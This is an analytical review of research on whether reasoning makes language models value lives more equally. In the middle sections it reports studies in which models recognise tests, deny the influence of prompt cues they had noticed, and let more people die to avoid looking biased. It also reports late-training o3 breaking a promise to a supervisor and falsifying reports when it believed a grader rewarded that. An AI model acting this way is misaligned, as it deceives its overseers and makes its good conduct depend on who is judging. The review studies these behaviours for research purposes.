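In the first experiment, 173 students saw several pairs of bets, each with a safe bet and a risky one, and chose which they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Anyone who prefers the safe bet should want more money for it, but 127 of the students (73%) put a higher price on the risky bet every time they had chosen the safe one. Students rarely chose the risky bet and then put a higher price on the safe one, and 83% never did. Random errors would have produced many reversals in both directions. The students also reported equally strong preferences whether or not their prices matched their choices, so they were not simply indifferent.

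Lichtenstein and Slovic explain the pattern by how people set prices. A seller starts from the amount to be won and adjusts it downwards, usually by too little. This leaves hardly any room for error when the amount is $4 but a lot when it is $16, and the students' prices for the risky bets averaged $3.56 more than the bets were worth. A choice between two bets has no such starting figure, so the probabilities count for more. A second experiment, with 49 pairs, supports this explanation. The size of the possible losses affected only people's choices, and the size of the possible winnings affected only their prices.

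Theories of rational choice assume *procedure invariance*, meaning that two equivalent ways of asking should elicit the same preference. Here they elicited opposite preferences, so the method of asking must have helped produce the answer. We can't keep the assumption by treating the choice as genuine and the price as a mistake because, as Slovic points out, calling a price too high only means it is too high compared with the choice.

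The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate preference reversals by controlling for thirteen possible flaws in the original work, but the reversals remained. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) found the same pattern in bets and in delayed payments, where people chose the sooner payment but put a higher value on the later one. According to Slovic, the reversals finally disappeared in a market with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The traders may have discovered preferences they already had, or they may have formed consistent ones in response to the penalties.

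Thinking harder does not always settle the matter either. In May 1968 (the date is from Lichtenstein and Slovic's *The Construction of Preference*, a later book with the same title as Slovic's article), Lichtenstein interviewed a student who always chose the safe bet but priced it at 400 points and the risky one at 550. In the transcript, Lichtenstein explains that the student would buy the risky bet for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet, and sell that back for 401, losing 149 points each time. The student saw the problem at once and considered lowering the 550 to 399, but said that this would only be to look rational, since the bet was worth more than that. The student would not have been happier playing the risky bet, either. After half an hour of pressing, both answers still felt right to the student, and they still conflicted. This is only one student, but it is hard to say which settled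 preference the questioning should have uncovered.

### What this implies for models

A language model can construct a preference as it reasons, because it writes one token at a time and each token depends on everything before it, including the model's own earlier sentences. A trace that opens with the number of lives at stake may therefore lead to a different preference than one that opens with the quality of hospitals in the two countries.

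Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, describe this process in an early experiment with GPT-4. They offered the model a choice between a smaller reward in a month and a larger one later. When they told it to explain its thinking first, it became more patient, though still less patient than people are in similar studies. GPT-4 typically listed reasons, such as uncertainty or what one could do with the money in the meantime, and then chose based on them. Goli and Singh compare this to priming in human subjects. The reasons also varied with the question. GPT-4 mentioned risk more often when the extra wait was longer.

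The result is consistent with GPT-4 already having a view about waiting when it began the list. Someone who thinks reasoning reveals values could say that the list corrected a hasty answer. The two views differ on the effect of the starting point, which includes the wording, the surrounding task and the first consideration to come up. If reasoning reveals a value, these should matter less and less as the model reasons. If reasoning constructs the value, as in Scanlon's deliberative interpretation of reflective equilibrium, any of them may change the value the model reaches.

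Even without reasoning, models show something like preference reversal. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in different countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, the model had to favour one side, and it valued the lives unequally, much as Mazeika and colleagues had reported. When the scale had a fifth, neutral point, GPT-4o consistently valued the lives equally. The paper concludes that researchers largely construct such answers by the way they ask.

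That conclusion goes a little too far. GPT-4o may have valued the lives equally all along, but the four-point scale had no option for that. Or it may choose a neutral option whenever a question looks sensitive. Using unequal numbers would help distinguish these explanations, because a model that values all lives equally should prefer saving a hundred Filipinos to saving one Norwegian instead of choosing the midpoint.

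*Mind the Gap* (2026) gives some reason to suspect the second explanation. It let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when they stated their preferences between values. The share of such answers ranged from 48.2% to 100% across the models. "Depends" is a sensible reply to many moral questions, but it is not a judgment that two things have equal value. Forced choices may bring out many preferences that a model would not otherwise have expressed.

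### The same choice inside different writing tasks

Trhlik and colleagues tested most directly whether the end point depends on the context. Their five settings, which ranged from a bare question to a video script, produced very different exchange rates. They created each setting with two lines of text. A line at the top named the writing task, and a line after the two options told the model to reason within that task before choosing. They didn't tell the model to play a character, because people would expect a different character to have different values.

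When Llama 3.3 70B ranked countries on questions such as which has the more interesting culture, the writing task mattered much more than the phrasing. Paraphrasing significantly changed 8.9% of the countries' positions, while switching to a different writing task changed 35.6%.

To find out whether the reasoning was responsible, they repeated the utility experiment on one model, Qwen3-30B, with an instruction to answer immediately.

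| Qwen3-30B, across the five settings | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Largest exchange rate divided by smallest, median pair | 1.36 | 2.33 |
| Share of comparisons with a significant change in rank | 18.8% | 29.4% |
| Outcomes that moved five or more places | 20 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| Lowest rank correlation between two settings, human lives only | 0.91 | 0.42 |

The paper's comparison gives 2.47 with reasoning on, but that is the average for all five models. Qwen's figure, which appears elsewhere in the paper, is 2.33. With either figure, the exchange rates depended more on the setting when reasoning was on, which the constructing view predicts and the simplest revealing view does not.

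Some of the difference between the runs with and without reasoning may come from the added context in the reasoning prompts. With reasoning off, the second line of text was the same in every setting and only asked for an answer. With reasoning on, that line named the writing task again and told the model to reason within it.

The last row of the table is also ambiguous. Its 14 outcomes are one death averted and one healthy year of life added in each of seven world regions. The correlation of 0.42 could mean that Qwen constructed a different ranking of regions for each writing task. It could also mean that reasoning made Qwen value the regions almost equally, so that tiny differences decided their order and lowered the correlation. The exchange rates between regions would distinguish these explanations, but an average over all pairs cannot, because it also includes outcomes involving dolphins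 and debts.

Trhlik and colleagues repeated the country rankings with Llama 3.3 70B. When the writing task changed, the shifts that occurred were larger with reasoning on, although fewer comparisons showed a significant difference (22 of 60, compared with 41 with reasoning off). The lower count seems to be because reasoning made the answers less consistent, which makes small shifts harder to detect. Llama gave the same answer in both option orders 81.6% of the time with reasoning and 87.7% without it.

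For the four questions of taste, the researchers also subtracted the average rank of the richer countries of the Global North from that of the Global South, so that zero would mean no favouritism. When the question was asked on its own, reasoning reduced Llama's gap in favour of the North from 3.35 places to 2.68. In the video script, it reduced the gap from 2.38 to 0.67, so the size of the reduction depended heavily on what the model was supposed to be writing. These results come from one model, and judging which country has better "vibes" is very different from judging whose life to save. But if the same thing happens with lives, there is no single figure for how impartial a model becomes when it reasons.

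The reasoning traces also changed with the task. For news articles, the models settled on a winner about halfway through the trace, but for the bare question and the video script they did so only in the final third. The bare question also produced the most hedging, so it seems to prompt its own style of reasoning, even though researchers usually treat it as the neutral case.

### Ten human values, before and after reasoning

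The constructing view does not predict which values reasoning will produce, so it gives no reason to expect a general shift towards impartiality. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on whether such a shift occurs, with tests of 106 models. It uses a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which sorts human values into ten kinds and arranges them in a circle. *Self-transcendence*, made up of universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and benevolence (concern for people one is close to), is opposite *self-enhancement*, which includes achievement and power.

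Zhang and colleagues gave the models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, and converted the answers into a score for each of the ten values. They compared direct answers with answers given after the instruction "Let's think step by step".

If reasoning generally made models more impartial, we would expect universalism in particular to rise. It hardly changed, and neither did the rest of self-transcendence. The largest increases were in hedonism (0.056) and achievement (0.047), while power fell slightly (0.014). Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning pushes models towards self-enhancement and conservative values, but that seems a strong reading of such small changes, especially since power fell, and the lack of a rise in universalism is the more useful finding.

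This evidence counts against a general drift towards impartiality, but not against every narrower one. A survey question about the importance of helping others measures something closer to impartial beneficence than to equal treatment. A model could answer it the same way with and without reasoning, yet stop favouring one nationality in forced choices when it reasons. The averages may also hide models that moved in opposite directions. Some models had *instruction tuning*, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. In the plots for individual models, these moved fairly directly towards the human average when they reasoned, while models without it scattered more. So how reasoning changes a model's answers seems to depend partly on its training.

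### Does reasoning make context matter more or less?

Zhang and colleagues also measured how far a model's values bend to its situation, and here their result appears to contradict the one for Qwen. They put each question into 625 situations, which combined five levels of four kinds of pressure: economic conditions, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy. For each value and each kind of pressure they fitted

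shift in value = χ·p − γ·p²

where p is the strength of the pressure, χ is how strongly the value responds at first, and γ is how quickly the response levels off. Ten values and four pressures give 40 numbers χ. Their overall size, the square root of the sum of their squares, fell from 1.58 without reasoning to 1.39 with it. The paper's text calls this a drop of 8%, but 1.39 divided by 1.58 is 0.88, a ratio that the paper itself reports, so the drop is 12%.

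Reasoning therefore made values less sensitive to context in one study and exchange rates more sensitive to it in the other. Both results can be true, partly because the studies measured different things. Trhlik and colleagues' exchange rates are ratios of utilities, so a small change in a utility near zero can change the rate a lot. If an outcome has a utility of 0.1 in the news article and 0.2 in the school essay, its rate against an outcome with a utility of 2 in both falls from 20 to 10. That shift of 0.1 halves the rate but would barely change an average over hundreds of survey answers.

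The instructions also differed. "Let's think step by step" doesn't mention the situation, so a model can reason about the survey question and lose track of the background. Trhlik and colleagues told their models to reason within the writing task, which keeps the reasoning focused on that task.

The breakdown of the 12% suggests a further explanation. Sensitivity to economic conditions, norms and hierarchy fell by 10% to 14%, but sensitivity to risk rose by 13%. A model can write down a danger to the community and weigh it as a reason, whereas the fact that superiors hold an opinion is a poor argument once written down. Perhaps reasoning increases the influence of the parts of the context that the model treats as reasons in its trace, and reduces the influence of the rest. That would fit the constructing view well, but it is a guess made after seeing the results. A fairer test would keep Trhlik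 and colleagues' writing tasks and drop the instruction to reason within them.

### A reworded question, with no reasoning at all

Soon after Mazeika and colleagues published their exchange rates, an outside researcher reran the tests on GPT-4o with their code and changed only the question. The original question asked which of two pieces of news the model would prefer, for instance that 600 Christians or 500 Muslims had been saved from terminal illness. It did not say what happened to the other group. The new question said that the other group died, so the model chose between 600 Christians living and 500 Muslims dying, or the reverse. GPT-4o still had to reply with a single letter.

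In the rerun, the exchange rate was 6.2 American lives to one Japanese life with the original wording and 1.7 with the new wording. The rate between Christian and atheist lives fell from 5.9 to 1.4, and the rate between Nigerian and American lives, the two ends of the list, fell from about 12 to about 2. Adding a few words therefore brought the rates much closer to 1, as Mazeika reported for reasoning.

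The critic argued that GPT-4o had been judging the outcomes as news. News that a Nigerian has recovered from malaria is simply good, but the same news about an American also implies that someone caught malaria in the United States, perhaps in an outbreak. GPT-4o could therefore prefer the Nigerian news without valuing Nigerian lives more. Mazeika replied that the experiment specified only "terminal illness", which people die of everywhere, and that some change in the utilities was to be expected because stating the other group's fate describes a different state of the world. The first point is a fair reply to the malaria example, but it does not explain why the new wording shrank the gaps so much.

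On the constructing view, each question produced its own set of rates from GPT-4o, and neither set is the real one. A defender of the revealing view can reasonably reply that procedure invariance applies only to equivalent questions, and these were not equivalent, since one left out who dies. If a confusing ballot paper leads people to vote for the wrong candidate, a clearer one does not construct their political opinions. Similarly, the clearer question may have brought out a value GPT-4o already held, and reasoning may work by supplying the missing clarification.

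I find the reply convincing for these reruns, but it needs some independent standard of clarity.

Otherwise any wording will count as clear if it produces equal rates and as confusing if it doesn't. The new question also includes both numbers in both options, which may simply have made GPT-4o give more weight to the numbers. As the invented examples earlier showed, that alone can bring a rate closer to 1 even if a model still decides every tie by nationality.

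The reply at least leads to a prediction. If reasoning helps only by clarifying the question, it should change the rates a lot with the original wording but very little with the new, clearer wording. If it still changes them a lot with the new wording, it must also be doing something else.

### Do different starting points lead to the same place?

Ambiguity is a less natural explanation when the question is clear and only its setting changes. Cook, Modig and colleagues, in *What Do LLMs Want?*, found that models behaved differently when the same decision was presented as a currency exchange rather than as a division of resources. Even so, a model could have the same settled value in both settings and be guessing what each one calls for. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate a change in a model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects.

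A better way to tell the two views apart is to follow the answers as the reasoning gets longer. Researchers could start one model from several contexts, let it reason for 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, and measure the exchange rate each time. For each length L they would calculate

S(L) = ln(largest rate) − ln(smallest rate)

across the contexts. If the model has a settled value that reasoning uncovers, S should shrink towards the level of random noise. If reasoning constructs the value, S may stay where it is or grow.

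The Qwen results give two points on this curve. For the median pair of outcomes, S rose from ln 1.36, or 0.31, with no reasoning to ln 2.33, or 0.85, with up to 768 tokens of reasoning. But the instructions changed along with the length. The limit of 768 tokens is also short by the standards of current models, so the contexts might still converge with longer reasoning.

Researchers could also write the first sentence of the trace themselves, sometimes about the number of lives and sometimes about the countries, and let the model continue. If the opening still affects the answer after several pages of reasoning, the model is probably building its preference from what it has written. If the model reaches the same answer whatever the opening, something more stable is guiding it.

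That stable thing need not be a value in the sense the revealing view requires. Training could have taught the model to end every discussion of nationality by stating that all lives are equal, and this habit alone would lead it to the same conclusion from every starting point.

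## The view that reasoning performs approved norms

The third explanation requires only a habit of this kind. On the performing view, a model that values Norwegians and Filipinos more equally after reasoning has recognised a type of question and given the approved answer it learned in training, rather than uncovering a value or working one out.

People do something similar in job interviews. Suppose a manager who mostly hires old schoolmates faces a panel that asks about fair recruitment. After a moment's thought, the manager describes scoring every applicant against the same criteria. The manager may sincerely believe that recruitment should work this way. But the panel has learned only that the manager knows the norm. To find out whether the norm guides the manager's hiring, the panel would have to look at whom the manager has hired.

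Developers train models largely by rewarding answers that evaluators approve of. On this view, reasoning lets a model use what it has learned about approval. For example, it can write that the question compares two nationalities, that such questions often test for bias, and that a good answer would show no bias.

### Socially desirable answers

*Social desirability bias* is the tendency to answer in ways that others will view favourably. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) quotes an item from a 1960 scale for detecting it: "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake." Few people can truthfully agree, so someone who agrees with many statements like this is probably trying to look good.

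*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) found the same bias in a wide range of models that answered personality questionnaires. A review, *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), adds that models avoid reporting less desirable values, such as hedonism, when asked directly but reveal them when asked indirectly. Forced choices between lives are supposed to be indirect questions. But a model that reasons first can spell out what the choice is about, which makes it something like a direct question.

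The clearest measurement comes from *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026). The researchers gave nine models invented personalities, so they knew what the accurate answers would be. On ordinary rating scales, the models' answers shifted far towards the socially desirable ones. When the models instead had to compare two equally desirable statements, the shift was much smaller and the answers still reflected the assigned personalities.

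Nobody can match choices between lives in this way, because the approved answer is a pattern across many choices rather than one of the two options. A model can produce the pattern if it knows that the larger group should win and that choices between groups of equal size should split evenly.

*PACIFIC* (2026) attributes the bias to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give more of the kinds of answers that human judges prefer. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. When a model guessed users' personalities from their stated preferences, it identified every "high" trait but at most 40% of the "low" ones. Comparing the same model before and after RLHF would settle the cause.

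One result from the previous section fits poorly with the view that reasoning performs approved norms. When models reasoned about survey questions, their hedonism scores rose slightly and their universalism scores hardly changed. If reasoning mainly helped models look good, we would expect hedonism to fall and universalism to rise.

### Recognising a test

A model has to recognise that it is being tested before it can tailor its answers to an examiner. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, describe this ability, called *evaluation awareness*, as common in the most capable models. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites an earlier finding that Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognised alignment tests in particular, and often understood their exact purpose. The ability also seems to grow with model size, and *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably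 in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that it does so along a regular curve.

A question that asks for a one-letter choice between saving nine Nigerians and saving ten Americans is not much like anything a real user would ask. We should probably assume that a capable model can recognize this.

Models can also register a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. In all six models, the best probe scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This shows that the models' internal activity contains information about whether a prompt is a test, but not that the models use it. If a model can recognise a test before it writes anything, there is less reason to treat quick answers as candid and reasoned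 ones as a performance.

### Training a model to consult a policy

Developers can produce approved answers in two quite different ways. One is to teach the model the rules and train it to think about them before it answers. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company did this for its o-series, its first models with built-in reasoning.

OpenAI began with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. It placed the relevant policy text in front of each training prompt and had the model write reasoning that referred to the policy. It then deleted the policy text from the examples and trained the model on what was left, so the model had to learn to recall the policy unaided. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a second model that was given the policies scored the answers.

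In OpenAI's example, a user uses a simple letter code to ask how to take untraceable payments for a pornographic website. The o1 model decodes the message in its chain of thought, restates the rule against helping people evade the police, and refuses.

In earlier methods, including RLHF, developers used the written rules only to decide which answers to reward, and the model had to infer the rules from examples. OpenAI also lists having to respond instantly as one cause of safety failures. If a policy affects answers through the reasoning, then on any topic it covers, we would expect answers given with reasoning to follow it more closely than answers given without. However, OpenAI's published results concern harmful requests and unnecessary refusals, so expecting the same for bias between groups is an extrapolation.

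The claim that a model's reasoning performs approved norms sounds less like an accusation in light of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rules for its models. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* states that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but that it does not want its models to pursue this goal autonomously. The models should follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. So a model that applies a norm because the norm was set for it is doing roughly what OpenAI intends, as long as it also applies the norm when nobody is checking.

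The Spec has since come to rely more on models' judgment. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganises it around five values and asks models to act well in situations their instructions don't cover. The update also adds a default of following relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), current models do not yet fully follow the new text, and OpenAI is exploring training to help them internalise it.

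It may be hard to get a model to internalise norms using easy examples. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and give little guidance for difficult cases. A model that has seen only cases where fairness and saving lives favour the same answer could learn to invoke fairness without learning what to do when the two conflict.

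### Training a model to please its grader

The other route needs no written rules. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's attempts, and training reinforces whatever scores well. The developers hope the model learns to do the task, but it may instead learn to work out what the grader rewards, which is called *reward-seeking*. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, the two kinds of model behave identically.

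In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to separate them by changing what a model believed about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changed too.

The researchers implanted the beliefs through further training because models become suspicious when the grader's wishes are put in the prompt. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, includes a transcript in which a model sides with users over the grader because it thinks that graders will reward siding with users. For each belief, the researchers generated about 4,600 invented memos, news articles and academic papers describing what the grader and another authority each preferred. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the model had no example to copy.

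A single belief would not be enough. If a model learns that the grader likes double quotation marks in computer code and starts using them, it may have concluded that users like them as well. Højmark and colleagues therefore set two authorities against each other and trained two copies of the model. In one copy's documents, the grader wants double quotes and OpenAI's leadership wants single quotes, while in the other copy's documents the preferences are swapped. The measure is

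grader gap = R(grader wants double, leadership wants single) − R(grader wants single, leadership wants double)

where R is how often the copy uses double quotes. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on. When the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and leadership, the gap changed comparatively little.

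In the most relevant test, which concerned honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
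| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case, the documents said leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader rewarded, though someone who saw only the 9% would call it honest. The same pattern appeared in a second test, on falsifying reports.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please one authority. On short coding tasks, it identified the right authority every time. On the other three sets of tasks, it failed for one model, which was trained to please users but came out leaning slightly towards the grader. The o3 results also come from one training run, and these versions had not had the safety training that released models go through.

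The experiment shows that ordinary training can make a seemingly good value depend on who is judging. If graders reward equal treatment, a model's equal treatment could also depend on who is judging. The experiment did not measure impartiality or compare results with and without reasoning.

The two routes lead to different predictions. A model that has learned to consult a policy should value groups more equally whenever it reasons, whether or not anyone is judging, while one that has learned to please graders should do so only when it believes a grader wants equality.

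### Cues that point both ways

*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing these ideas on choices between lives. The researchers asked models which of two groups they would prefer to see saved from death. Each group had 1 to 10 members, and the groups differed in gender, age, wealth, handedness or nationality (American or Nigerian). Every combination of sizes appeared in both orders, with eight trials per comparison.

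Blandfort and colleagues then added a cue favouring one group and, separately, the same cue favouring the other. The table gives the average effect of each of the seven cues on how often the models chose the favoured group. Some statistically significant effects went against the cue, which they call backfires, and the last column gives the share that did.

| Cue in favour of a group | Average shift | Backfires |
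|---|---|---|
| Three example choices that save this group although it is smaller | 21.1 points | 9.0% |
| The model is told that it belongs to the group | 18.8 points | 5.0% |
| A helpful and thoughtful AI would favour the group | 16.2 points | 31.4% |
| Favouring the group would make the user really happy | 15.6 points | 8.1% |
| The user would personally save the group | 15.6 points | 10.1% |
| People in a recent survey preferred to save the group | 10.7 points | 30.9% |
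| The user heard somewhere that people tend to save the group | 6.7 points | 37.5% |

The models were DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.3 70B, each with reasoning on and off. On average a cue moved choices by 15.0 percentage points. Repeating the questions without a cue moved choices by 1.1 points. The same method shifted choices by 17.7 points on BBQ, which asks questions about social stereotypes, and by 12.3 points on DailyDilemmas, which presents everyday moral conflicts.

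Choosing two groups equally often without cues was weak evidence that a model was impartial. In 44% of the conditions where a model showed no detectable preference between the groups, cues pushed it significantly more easily towards one group than the other. For example, Grok with reasoning off chose men and women about equally often. When Blandfort and colleagues told it that it was male, its choices didn't change, but when they told it that it was female, it saved the women 99% of the time.

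Of the significant effects, 17.7% were backfires, in which a cue shifted choices away from the group it favored. In one case involving age, GPT-5.2 saved the older group in 42% of choices without a cue. With reasoning on, this fell to 16% when the user stated a preference for the young, but it also fell, to 29%, when the user stated a preference for the old. A similar backfire appeared under all ten rewordings the researchers tried.

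Blandfort and colleagues also asked some of the models afterwards whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence them and, if so, whether it had worked. In 78% of backfires, pooled over the choices between lives and BBQ, the model correctly named the cue but denied that it had made any difference. On the performing view, this denial is part of the performance, because an unbiased assistant is supposed to be unmoved by such cues. But the model may have no access to what moved it. The figure also covers only two models, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, and comes almost entirely from GPT-5.2. In DeepSeek's few backfires on choices between lives, it usually reported that the cue had pushed it the other way.

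### What reasoning changed

Without any added cue, the models looked more impartial with reasoning on than with it off. They saved the larger group in 97% of cases, up from 82%, and chose the group they favoured overall 55% of the time, down from 67%.

The 55% average doesn't rule out models that still decide every tie by group, like the steep-slope model in the earlier invented example. Of the 100 combinations of group sizes, each group is larger in 45 and the remaining 10 are ties. A model that always saved the larger group and gave every tie to Americans would therefore choose Americans in 45 + 10 = 55% of cases. We can partly rule this out for GPT-5.2, since with reasoning it chose each gender, handedness and nationality almost exactly half the time. But it saved the poor over the rich in 74% of choices.

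Reasoning also changed how much each cue affected the models' answers. In the choices between lives, the effects of the social cues (the user's preference, the emotional appeal and the assigned identity) fell by 65% on average, while the effect of the three example choices rose by 223%. On BBQ, the effects of the social cues fell only slightly, and the effect of the examples rose by 251%.

One possible explanation appears in the reasoning traces, where models often dismissed a user's wishes as a poor reason for saving one group over another but treated the examples as clues to a hidden rule. After seeing examples that favoured right-handed people, Grok identified the pattern and then searched for a reason why right-handed people might matter more. This behaviour fits rather well with a model that reasons about what the task rewards, and is hard to reconcile with one that reasons its way to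 a firm commitment to equality.

Some traces explicitly mention a possible test. One from DeepSeek includes the line "Maybe it's a test of whether you are influenced by such suggestions." GPT-5.2's traces sometimes include the remark that there is "no policy issue here" or a concern about "seeming political", as we might expect given that its developer trains models to consult policies. But Blandfort and colleagues treat these traces as a secondary finding and do not report how common they are.

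Backfires made up 24–25% of significant effects with reasoning off and only 7–9% with reasoning on. For GPT-5.2, the share fell from 75% to 27%. This counts against the simplest version of the performing view, because if models resisted cues after noticing a test while reasoning, backfires should be more common with reasoning on. GPT-5.2's answers without reasoning already leaned against the cues, so whatever norm lies behind this seems to work without a written trace. Reasoning mostly replaced it with the norm of saving more people.

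### Saving nine instead of ten

Fairness, discrimination or bias often come up in the traces behind the backfires. When a cue favoured Americans, some models refused to choose them to avoid appearing nationalistic, even when the Americans were the larger group. In one case, a model saved 9 Nigerians instead of 10 Americans. When the groups differed in handedness, models often saved the left-handed minority to make up for supposed discrimination.

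This fails the test of equal treatment when we swap the groups, so it is not impartiality taken a little too far.

| Choice | Equal treatment | Overcorrection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Americans or 9 Nigerians | Saves the 10 | Saves the 9 |
| 9 Americans or 10 Nigerians | Saves the 10 | Saves the 10 |

The overcorrecting model saves the Nigerians both times. In the first choice, it saves them because of their nationality and one more person dies as a result, just as would happen with a model that openly preferred Nigerians. The value of the lives could justify that choice only if one Nigerian counted for at least 10/9, or about 1.1, Americans. In another trace, DeepSeek considered a more extreme choice, saving 3 Nigerians rather than 10 Americans "to show that we value Nigerian lives equally", which would instead show that it valued them unequally.

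With reasoning on and no cue, GPT-5.2 chose Nigerians 51% of the time. This rose to 63% when the prompt mentioned a survey that favoured *Americans*. A model that always saved the larger group could choose Nigerians at most 55% of the time, by choosing them in every tie. So GPT-5.2 must have let a larger group of Americans die in at least 8% of all these choices.

Someone who gives priority to the worst off might defend saving the nine, and GPT-5.2 did sometimes appeal to equity in choices between rich and poor. But in the nationality traces, the stated reason is mostly to avoid a bias towards Americans. That concern is about how the choice reflects on the model, and it would disappear if the prompt did not mention a survey, although the same people would still be in danger.

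The fairness explanation has limits too. On BBQ, models cited discrimination or resistance to influence as the main reason in only about 5% of the backfires that Blandfort and colleagues analysed. Reasoning also changes which ethical theory a model cites more often than it changes the verdict, and a trace need not state what determined the answer. A mention of fairness therefore suggests why a model made a choice but doesn't prove it.

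### When following a norm is enough

A good objection to the contrast between performing a norm and holding a value is that performing a norm can lead someone to value it. Suppose a nurse learned in training to treat patients by urgency and never by nationality, and at first followed the rule to get good marks. Twenty years later, alone on a night shift, the nurse still follows it, even when that means making an influential patient wait and facing a complaint in the morning. It would be odd to say that the nurse is only performing, because the nurse values fairness and the marks explain how that came about.

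Philosophers who hold a *dispositional* account would agree. On this account, to believe or value something is to be disposed to act, speak and react in certain ways across a wide range of situations. In Gilbert Ryle's well-known example from 1949, someone who believes the ice is thin will say so, but will also skate carefully and warn other people. No further inner fact makes the belief real. On this view, if a model reliably treats groups equally, even when it is unobserved and has to give something up to do so, then it values equal treatment in the only sense that matters, whether it acquired the disposition from a policy document or from a grader.

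Current evidence suggests that models often fail these demanding conditions. A disposition that one sentence can shift by 15 points is not very reliable. In the promise experiment, keeping the promise meant leaving the task unfinished, and late in training o3 usually broke the promise when it believed the grader cared about finishing. On a dispositional account, that model would have a fairly stable disposition to do what the grader rewards and a much weaker one to keep promises.

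On this account, an agent can also hold a value only partly. A model might be disposed to treat groups equally when it reasons but not when it answers immediately, like a person who is fair when they have time to think. It would then be a mistake to ask which disposition is the model's real value, since a complete description includes both.

Some people reply that language models are role-players. In 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed that we think of a chatbot as playing a character, usually a helpful assistant, because the underlying model has learned to continue text in the voices of many characters. An actor may spend ten years playing a judge who is always honest, even when it harms him, but the audience learns little from this about how the actor fills in his tax return. Likewise, equal treatment may belong to the assistant character, and asking a model whose life to save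 and then inviting it to reason may bring out that character.

Assigning the models an identity easily changed their choices, which gives this view some support. But an actor shows other dispositions offstage. If a model played the assistant in every situation, the distinction between the role and the model would make no difference to anyone dealing with it. The disagreement is therefore about how easily a model can be moved out of the role, and by what. Reasoning seems to make a model more likely to stay in the role when it is assigned another identity, but less likely to when it is shown a few bad examples.

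### Taking the judge away

Both sides of that dispute need an experiment that tests whether reasoning still makes a model's valuations more equal when the model has no reason to think anyone is judging it.

One method is to hide the choice inside an ordinary task. A forum post, *Stated values, revealed habits*, recommends this for research on how models treat animals, arguing that toy dilemmas are too unrealistic to predict what models do in actual use. For nationality, a researcher might ask a model to plan a delivery of vaccines to forty clinics, with the patients' countries in one column of a long spreadsheet. A second version would swap the countries and change nothing else. To see whether the choice is hidden well enough, the researcher could use a tool from Li and colleagues that checks how easily models recognise a given task as a test.

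The quantity to measure is the difference between reasoning's effect in an obvious test and its effect in a disguised task. If reasoning cut the share of ties that go to the favoured country from 80% to 55% in the obvious test, but only from 80% to 75% in the disguised task, then 20 of the 25 points of apparent improvement would depend on the setting.

Even so, this result would not prove that the model was performing. The constructing view also predicts that a different setting will produce different values, and a model planning delivery routes may never think about nationality. The method of Højmark and colleagues avoids this problem by keeping the prompt the same and changing only the model's beliefs about its grader. One copy of a model would learn that graders reward valuing all nationalities equally, while its developers want it to put one country first. The other copy would learn that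 graders reward putting one country first, while its developers want equality. Both would then make the same choices between lives, with reasoning on and off. If reasoning moved both copies towards equality, pleasing the grader could not explain the shift. If it moved each copy towards what it believed its grader wanted, there would be little reason to think that reasoning had made the model more impartial.

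## Equal treatment of groups with and without reasoning

In choices between lives, reasoning has mostly moved models towards equality. Mazeika reported that exchange rates between lives in different groups came closer to 1, and Blandfort and colleagues found that the models they tested chose their favoured group less often. But few organisations ask a model which of two groups should live. A bank is more likely to ask whether an individual loan applicant will repay. Outside life-and-death choices, reasoning has made some models treat groups more equally and others less.

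### Word associations

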